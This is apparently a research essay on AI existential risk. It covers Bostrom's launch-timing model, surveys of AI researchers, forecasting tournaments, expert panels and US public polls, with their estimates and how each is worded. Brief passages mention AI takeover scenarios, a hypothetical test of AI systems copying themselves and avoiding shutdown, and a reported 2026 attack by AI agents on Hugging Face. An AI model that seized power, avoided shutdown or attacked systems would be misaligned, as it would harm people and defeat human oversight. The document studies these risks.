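In the models, death is the worst possible outcome. Some critics think a failed launch could be much worse, for example if a small group kept control of AI and used it to dominate everyone else forever. Others answer that nobody would need human servants once machines did everything better. But cruelty doesn't require an economic motive, and powerless victims couldn't stop it.

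Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, and he takes this as a reason to accept a higher chance of building one, perhaps as high as 100%. His argument holds only if the survivors' lives are worth living. If a failed launch instead brought 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, the highest acceptable chance of failure would fall from 97% to 49%. If misery counted ten times as much as happiness, it would fall to about 9%. Nobody knows how likely such outcomes are, but leaving them out makes haste look better than it is.

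### Longer lives without superintelligence

The comparison with surgery works only if there is no other treatment. Several critics complained that Bostrom does not estimate the chance that ordinary medicine, or AI systems much weaker than superintelligence, will slow ageing in the next few decades.

Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough of this kind would justify a longer wait. In one scenario, where AGI is already available and carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the best pause is 6.3 years. If medicine had already cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. Even a treatment that didn't exist yet could justify a longer wait, because if people were confident that it would arrive within five years, most of them could expect to survive a 50-year delay.

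But he doubts that anyone should count on it. Research on ageing has made slow progress, and a new treatment might be too expensive for most of the world. He also thinks that AI just short of superintelligence might speed up this research, which would be another reason for any pause to come late. But it could equally be a reason to stop at that point, because if weaker systems can produce most of the medical benefit, people alive today have much less reason to risk building stronger ones.

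### How much the moral premise decides

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, although his astronomical waste argument depended on them. The table uses his model to show how much this choice matters. It again starts with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, with no discounting.

| Whose interests count | Best delay | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Living people, who care only about their own lifespans | 9.4 years | 19% |
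| Living people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations | 19.6 years | 6% |
| Everyone who could ever live | 41 years | 0.7% |

The middle row follows a suggestion from one of the paper's readers. Life expectancy falls from about 910 years to 819, but the risk of extinction also falls by two-thirds. The last row assumes that the only harm from waiting is the risk from other existential dangers, about 0.07 percentage points a year on Ord's estimates, and that superintelligence would end those dangers. It also assumes that safety research keeps up its pace for 41 years, which Bostrom thinks unlikely.

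Some critics find the first row's premise absurd. One argues that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have staked everything on any slim chance of escaping death, and humanity might have died out long ago.

Another critic compares two bargains. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people certainly die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same in both, but most people would be horrified by the second. The first is arguably worse, because it will probably leave nobody to carry on. Jones acknowledges a similar weakness in his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. He thinks people who see a difference might accept less risk.

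Bostrom replied that the 97% figure describes life expectancy and doesn't mean that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the expected results are the same. He says he wouldn't defend the premise as the whole truth about ethics, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can learn something by working out what each part implies.

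Häggström calls this a convenient way to deny responsibility. Bostrom can say that he only followed a premise to its conclusion, while people who want to build AI quickly quote the conclusion without the premise. The paper states that its results don't support any particular policy. But it also calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, and a patient deciding whether to have surgery risks only their own life.

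## What researchers forecast for different time horizons

Bostrom's best launch date depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be at the start, and he tries risks from 5% to 80% without choosing one. Jones made up the yearly risks in his first model. Several organisations have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters for actual estimates, but the answers are hard to compare. Some of the questions about disaster give no date for it, and other questions concern only when advanced AI will arrive, which could be long before it does any harm.

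### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the 2023 round, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues responded to the survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

The main question about extinction set no time limit. Respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Other respondents received one of two variants, one limited to the next 100 years and the other about a disaster caused by humans' inability to control AI.

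| Version of the question in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Inability to control AI, no date | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the estimate in the last row shouldn't be higher than the one in the first. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But naming a specific cause seems to have made extinction feel more likely.

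The 100-year limit hardly changed the answers. Researchers may think nearly all the danger lies within the next century, or they may have given a number that matched their general worry and largely ignored the date. The odd result for loss of control makes the second explanation more plausible. Either way, the answers don't distinguish a disaster in 2035 from one in 2115, when nearly everyone alive today will be dead.

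Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, before this year's incidents, but published them only in September 2026. The median answer to the undated question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

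The median doubled, but this probably exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump when a modest share of them become slightly more worried. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to do everything people do, and the answers again depended on the wording. Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. The table shows the year by which respondents thought each was 50% likely.

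| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Machines that could do every task could also do every job, so the forecast date for all jobs shouldn't be later than the date for all tasks. In the 2024 round it was 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The average person alive today will die in the mid-2060s, so the choice of definition determines whether human-level AI is forecast well within their lifetime or a generation after their death.

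Both dates have moved closer with every survey round since 2022, but neither is a forecast of disaster. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also disagreed about what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

### Who answers, and what they have in mind

AI Impacts sent invitations to its latest survey to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. The 51% who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe were about 760 people, or 4% of those invited. The views of those who didn't reply are unknown. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried the field is.

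AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics underestimate how robust the method is. The invitations gave little hint of the topics, so fear of extinction was less likely to affect who took part. This is a reasonable defence, but many AI researchers know that the organisation is interested in existential risk. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Researchers at the leading companies also publish less than they used to, so the AI Impacts sample probably contains too few of them.

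Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. In an extreme case, the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be representative of other groups.

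Asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe may also prompt a concern they wouldn't have raised themselves. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes the survey's result as "a very different story" from the warnings in the news. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something already happening. But together they suggest that many researchers who give a figure like 10% don't treat it as an emergency.

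### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They had months to work on their forecasts and debate them in teams. They had to give probabilities of catastrophe and extinction by fixed dates, with catastrophe defined as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years and extinction as a population below 5,000.

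Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives median estimates for both groups. The experts in this table are the AI specialists.

| Disaster caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

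The groups disagreed much more about the near future than about the century as a whole. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. Both groups put most of the century's extinction risk (about 63% for the experts and 92% for the superforecasters) after 2050, when many of the people alive will be from generations not yet born.

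Nobody can check the forecasts for 2100 yet, but in 2025 the institute scored the forecasts for some of the tournament's short-term questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by the end of that year, and the experts 8.6%.

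The superforecasters were therefore poor at predicting the pace of AI progress, and their dates for dangerous AI are probably too late. They may still have been right about how likely such AI would be to kill people. Across all the questions whose answers were known by then, on AI and other subjects, they did about as well as the experts. The institute also found no clear link between participants' accuracy on those questions and their long-term estimates of risk.

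### Far apart on 2100, much closer on a thousand years

Participants in the tournament hardly persuaded each other, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). This is the project that traced the dispute to four factual questions.

The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this more narrowly than Greaves does, as extinction or a collapse so severe that, for at least a million years, either the population stays below one million or the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year. Over weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's final estimate was still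 about 170 times the sceptics'.

The institute also asked about a wider range of harms over the next 1,000 years, including drastic falls in human population or wellbeing caused by AI. The median probability was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics.

The typical sceptic therefore thought humanity would probably avoid such harm, but saw a considerable chance of it in the long run. The last two columns of the table show both answers as yearly hazards, assuming that the hazard is constant up to 2100 and constant at a different level afterwards, and that both questions are about the same kind of event.

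| Group | By 2100 | Over 1,000 years | Yearly hazard before 2100 | Yearly hazard after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 20% | 40% | 0.29% | 0.03% |
| Sceptical | 0.12% | 30% | 0.002% | 0.04% |

On these assumptions, the groups nearly agree about every century except this one. The worried participants' answers fit the "time of perils" hypothesis, in which risk is high now and later falls, in this case by about 90%. The sceptics' answers imply that risk is tiny until 2100 and then becomes about 25 times as high.

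But the questions were about different kinds of event, so some of the convergence comes from the wider definition. A sceptic might think AI will never reduce humanity to a million people but could easily make life miserable for billions. People who fear an AI takeover have also complained that the narrow definition leaves out cases in which AI systems seize power and kill billions but leave a sizeable population alive.

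Another of the institute's questions helps to separate the effect of the date from that of the definition. It kept the date of 2100 but covered any five-year period in which more than 60% of humans died. The worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The groups were closer than on existential catastrophe, but still much further apart than on the 1,000-year question. This suggests that the wider definition explains only some of the agreement over 1,000 years, and that the longer period explains much of the rest. That isn't certain, because nobody asked about the narrow definition over 1,000 years, and with 11 people in each group, a few unusual answers could have moved a median.

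Both groups gave a roughly 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, so they apparently don't disagree about when AI will become powerful. The sceptics expected AI to take longer to go far beyond that level, and expected society to respond to danger along the way.

Disagreement about dates should be easier to settle than disagreement about values, because the dates will eventually arrive, but settling it may take too long. If the worried group is right, the disaster itself could be the decisive evidence. The institute looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. The best it found was a test showing that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and even that would close only a small part of the gap on average.

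### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the industry regularly answer new questions alongside a group of superforecasters. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

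Panellists also gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table combines these estimates with the overall medians, which appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
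|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute reports that optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller accidents to lead to strict rules first.

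The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 is ten times as high as in the 2022 tournament, even though four of the eight years have passed without a catastrophe. Their estimate for 2100 has hardly changed. The experts' estimate for 2100 is less than half that of the tournament's AI specialists. The panel includes experts in other fields, so the lower estimate doesn't show that AI researchers have become less worried. But it doesn't support the idea that experts as a whole had become much more worried before the summer of 2026.

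The three dates make it possible to work out the yearly hazard in each period.

| Implied yearly hazard | 2026–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Experts | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The experts' overall hazard is nearly flat. This is compatible with McAleese's view that the danger spikes when the first superintelligence appears, because people who expect a spike but don't know when it will come have to spread its probability over many years.

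The experts put the cumulative risk at about 3% by the mid-2060s, when the average person alive today will have died, and 5% by 2100. According to these experts, AI is a serious but fairly unlikely danger to people alive today, and much of this century's risk comes after the average person alive today has died. Rapid progress would roughly double both figures.

The panel separately estimated when advanced AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, defines AGI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date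 was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Multiplying 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, far above the 2% chance of a catastrophe by then. So most panellists don't expect AGI to lead quickly to mass death. Even if they agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares on when such AI would arrive, they would probably still disagree about what it would do.

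The panel's arrival dates may be too late. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete 3.1-hour tasks at that reliability. The estimates for rapid progress deserve more weight from anyone who expects progress to keep exceeding the panel's forecasts.

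Some of the panel's questions are also easy to misread. One example, raised in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, is an early question about scenarios for 2030. Experts predicted what share of the panel would say that the rapid scenario best matched reality, answering 23% on average. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after critics objected. The two can be very different. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the probability of a majority choosing it would be zero.

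### Catastrophe within five years

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) seems far more alarming. It describes a study in late 2025 in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, including cyberattacks, false information and concentration of power. They thought that, under business as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030.

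The study that reported a chance of over 10% defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The institute's panel estimated a 0.3% chance of more than 800 million deaths, so the two results don't contradict each other. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of what the world produces in a year, which would make it a major accident but far smaller than the disasters this dispute is about.

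The two groups of experts still seem to have quite different expectations for the next five years. The institute's 2026 survey asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031, which implies a chance of about 15% by 2031. If the 18 risks in the other study were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 85%. The risks aren't independent, since a cyberattack can also spread false information, and some of the harm could build up gradually instead of coming from one event, but these caveats don't seem to explain the whole difference.

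In a smaller survey in October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. These answers can't be turned into probabilities, because someone who gives a disaster a 1% chance may well call it plausible.

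### Individuals who give a number and a date

News reports usually quote individuals rather than these studies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Financial Express's *'AI could kill all humans'* adds that this was not the company's official estimate, and that he considered the risk from current models low.

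Hinton told the BBC in the same week that a 10% chance of this within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His earlier estimate of 10% to 20% had no time limit. Together, the two estimates would put at least half of the risk within the next ten years, though he may not have meant them to be combined.

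Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, disagrees with both. In a 2024 podcast interview, he called fears of rogue superintelligence and AI-made biological weapons overstated. He expected gradual development and countermeasures to keep the danger manageable. LeCun gave no number in this argument, and Christiano gave none in his warning about losing control of AI, though Semafor quotes Christiano as placing the danger "in the very near term".

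Hubinger's figure implies a yearly hazard of at least 1.05%, about 15 times the panel experts' average of 0.07%. The real gap is larger, because Hubinger was talking about the death of everyone, while the panel also counted disasters that 90% of people survive. Using the calculation for ten-year forecasts given at the start, a 10% risk confined to the next decade gives the average living person about a 9% chance of being caught in the disaster. That is three times the lifetime chance that the panel's figures imply.

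There are good reasons to give statements like Hubinger's less weight than the surveys, even though he knows far more about AI systems than most superforecasters do, and researchers inside the companies see results that outsiders don't. Nobody chose the people making these statements as a sample, and reporters are more likely to quote a researcher who fears extinction than one who has never thought about it. The statements also aren't independent of each other. Hinton was probably responding to Hubinger's figure, which was in the news that week, so his agreement is weaker evidence than a separate estimate would be.

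Collections of interviews have the same weakness. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes 12 interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety researchers are overrepresented. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Surveys can't determine them scientifically either, but the people who run surveys at least fix the wording and report all the answers they get.

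News coverage can also change the period a forecast covers. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the danger as more than 10% "this decade", although the article itself correctly says "within the next decade". Hubinger's period runs until 2036, while "this decade" ends in 2030 at the latest. Applying the same 10% to the shorter period more than doubles the yearly risk.

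### The reasons people give

Probabilities alone don't explain why people disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined the arguments about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and company founders. They used language models to break each argument into its premises, including some the speaker left unstated. Two people checked 200 of the results and had no reservations about 196.

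The podcast contained 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and looked for the first point on which the two arguments differed. About 40% of these points concerned causes, such as whether people could recover from an AI system's failures, while 26% concerned forecasts, 19% present facts, and 11% values.

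LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether people can develop adequate defences against AI. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can develop defences as they go. He thinks everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter does. He also expects advances to spread too quickly for any one group to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy replies that a method of keeping superintelligence safe would have to work without error for a century or more. In ordinary computer security, people can fix a mistake and try again, but nobody could do that after extinction.

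The most common argument among optimists, made by ten speakers, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Another was that people design AI, so it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals and has no motive to harm anyone. Pessimists most often argued that a superintelligence could pursue goals that leave no place for humans, or that technology is advancing faster than people can supervise it.

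Even if superintelligence is 30 years away, most people alive today would still be living when it arrives, so the delay is no reason for them to ignore the danger. It would allow more time to prepare, and safety work may be more useful once researchers know what the dangerous systems will look like, which is a reason to put off some of it. Even a date 150 years away would reassure only people who care little about later generations or trust them to solve the problem in time.

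The first of these reasons is a value judgement and the second is a forecast. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, more than any other kind of premise. Their method tries to recover these, but it can find a disagreement only where two speakers reach opposite conclusions. Two guests who agreed that AI would be harmless until 2150 would both count as optimists about the near future, even if one thought preventing the later disaster was the most important task in the world and the other didn't care. The small share of disputes about values is therefore good evidence about arguments over whether a disaster will happen, but much weaker evidence about how people would weigh a disaster they agreed was far away.

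## What the public expects, and how it weighs later lives

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Over the following weeks several pollsters asked Americans how dangerous they thought AI was, and large majorities were worried. But the pollsters seldom asked when a disaster might happen, or whether it would harm people alive today or future generations.

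### The polls of September 2026

Public First, a London polling company, asked Americans about the risk of AI destroying humanity in a survey for the news site Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents called this outcome "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) treats all of them as afraid, but someone can see a moderate risk without being very afraid of it.

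Quinnipiac University Poll asked about concern instead of risk. In its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the dates and sample size. The news agency Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked about "serious harm to society", which could mean something much milder than extinction. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports their results.

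| Poll | Dates (September 2026) | Adults asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 | 2,064 | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to the 20th | 1,277 | 73% worry that AI companies do too little to prevent serious harm |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) adds that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

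These questions don't include a date, so the answers don't show whether people expect to live to see the disaster.

When Quinnipiac asked about the source of the danger, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. People can already misuse AI, so the larger group may have been thinking of a nearer danger than a takeover by superintelligence.

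Politico's poll also included a choice close to the one Bostrom models, between getting the benefits of AI sooner and making it safer. Given two options, 48% of respondents said that AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said that development should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be good and 13% that it would be bad. But nobody told these respondents that the benefits might include a cure for ageing, which makes delay so harmful in Bostrom's model.

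### Asking when

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, is one of the few pollsters to ask about specific periods. In April 2023 it asked 2,444 US adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Its *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* reports that 9% thought this at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. The polling company YouGov had recently asked a similar question with no time limit, and 44% thought extinction at least somewhat likely. YouGov offered different answer options, so the 50-year limit may not explain the whole difference.

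For many adults, the next 50 years are roughly the rest of their lives. Someone who was 30 when Rethink Priorities ran its survey would be 80 by the end. About three-fifths of the people who thought extinction moderately likely within 50 years did not think it moderately likely within 10, assuming that everyone who gave that answer for 10 years also gave it for 50.

These results are shares of people who are worried, not probabilities, so they are hard to compare with the experts' forecasts. In other surveys, respondents estimated a probability. Rethink Priorities reports that Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 15%. That is five times the median of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament and about 40 times that of the superforecasters. But the answers varied so widely that the median describes few people well, and the most common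 answer was about 1%, lower than the AI experts' median.

*Public opinion about existential risk* describes a survey about extinction from any cause over three periods.

| Period | Median estimate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 8% |
| 100 years | 5% | 16% |
| 500 years | 20% | 29% |

About a third of the 395 respondents put the risk of extinction in the next 50 years at zero. Based on the median answers, four-fifths of the coming century's risk falls in its second half, when most of today's adults will be dead. The typical respondent therefore saw extinction as a danger mainly to later generations, as did the tournament's forecasters.

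YouGov found a similar pattern in April 2023 when it asked 1,000 adult citizens about the end of the human race from any cause. Eighteen percent thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51% within a thousand.

Pollsters also rarely ask who would be harmed. A Pew Research Center survey from February 2026 partly did so, by asking Americans how AI would affect society and them personally over the next 20 years. Pew's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) reports that more people expected a negative effect than a positive one in both cases. Someone who expected to lose their job could give that answer, so it shows little about people's views on extinction.

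### Young and old

Young Americans worry more than older ones about AI ending humanity. In YouGov's poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. An obvious explanation is that young people expect to be alive when it happens. If so, the gap would suggest that people mostly worry about themselves.

But a 20-year-old also has more years in which to die in a nuclear war, and YouGov found no difference between age groups in concern about nuclear weapons. In the same poll, 30% of under-30s thought humanity was likely to end within ten years, more than twice the share among over-65s. Both groups were judging the same ten years, so the age gap must partly reflect different beliefs about the danger, not just different stakes in it.

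### Fear that people don't act on

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

The magazine also reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top issues, which leaves 2% who thought it likely and ranked AI as a top issue. So only about 7% of those who thought extinction likely treated AI as a top issue, compared with 6% of all voters. The 7% is rough because the poll figures are rounded, but thinking that AI was likely to end humanity seems to have had little effect on voters' priorities.

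The reported question gives no date, so these voters may have thought the end was centuries away and not cared what happened then. They may also have thought that no politician could prevent it. It is at least as likely that many had never considered the question before and gave an answer they would not defend for long.

Other surveys had similar results. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. When asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI. In August 2025, YouGov let people choose up to three causes, and 55% included nuclear war while 16% included robots or AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

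The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, asks people to name three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It offers no list, so anyone who mentions AI thought of it unprompted. The Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that about a quarter of the 300 people sampled named AI. This tests what people already believe better than asking how worried they are about AI. However, the sample came from an online survey panel, whose members may read more about technology than most people.

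### Why the numbers move

People often give inconsistent answers to questions about extinction. In the April 2023 poll, 43% of Americans were concerned about the end of the human race, but 46% were concerned about AI causing it. The second figure should be no higher, since it covers only one cause. YouGov thinks that naming a cause raised that figure, as seems to have happened in the AI Impacts survey of researchers.

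An October 2025 poll shows how easily a headline can hide such problems. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) also reports that 61% of the 1,770 respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If both majorities are real, at least a tenth of the sample must have given both answers. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, since terrorists could use an AI no cleverer than themselves to destroy humanity. But the most widely reported argument is that AI will kill everyone because it is cleverer than people.

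The way pollsters describe AI may matter too. Monmouth University called it "computers that can think for themselves" in January 2023, and only 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, 48% did in a Rethink Priorities survey. The two pollsters also gave respondents different answer options, but such a large gap suggests that many people had not yet made up their minds. Rethink Priorities warned that surveys on an unfamiliar subject may collect "pseudo-opinions".

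Support for slowing down has been steadier. YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it included only the fears of technology leaders, and 60% when it also included their critics' reply. People may find it easier to say what they want done about a danger than to estimate how likely it is.

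Low concern can also be real and well considered. In 2023 a group of AI researchers and company heads signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the reasons members of the public gave for disagreeing. Many said other problems mattered more, including 43% of the younger people who disagreed and 28% of the older ones. Another 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Some thought the danger deserved less attention because AI might become a threat later but wasn't one yet, and many of them also said other dangers were more imminent.

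### How many later lives equal one today?

People might put off dealing with a distant danger because there is still time, or because the lives at stake seem less important. Some researchers have tried to measure the second reason by asking people to choose between saving lives now and saving more lives later.

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), the economists Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney surveyed about 3,000 American households. Respondents chose between two government programmes that cost the same, such as one that would save 100 lives now and another that would save 200 lives in 50 years. Cropper and her colleagues varied the numbers and estimated that the typical respondent valued saving one life today as much as saving 6 lives in 25 years or 45 lives in 100 years.

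The first result implies a discount rate of about 7.4% a year and the second about 3.9%. At the higher rate, people would have wanted almost 1,300 lives 100 years from now for each life today, not 45. So most of the discounting happens in the early years, as it would if people favoured the generations closest to their own.

But these choices may not show that respondents valued future lives less. A respondent might expect medicine to save the later victims anyway, or doubt that a government would keep a programme going for 100 years. Either belief would be a reason to choose saving lives today, even for someone who thought a death was equally bad whenever it happened.

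Shane Frederick asked the question in several ways in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003). When he had people compare a death in the near future with one a century later, most judged both equally bad. Answers to other versions implied very different discount rates, so he doubted that choices like those in the 1994 survey revealed a stable preference for the present generation.

Frederick's direct question also has a weakness, because it makes impartiality the respectable answer and respondents give up nothing by saying that two deaths are equally bad. Someone could say so sincerely and still vote against a tax that would save lives in 2126. Together, the two studies show that people can accept equality as a principle and still favour the present when they have to choose.

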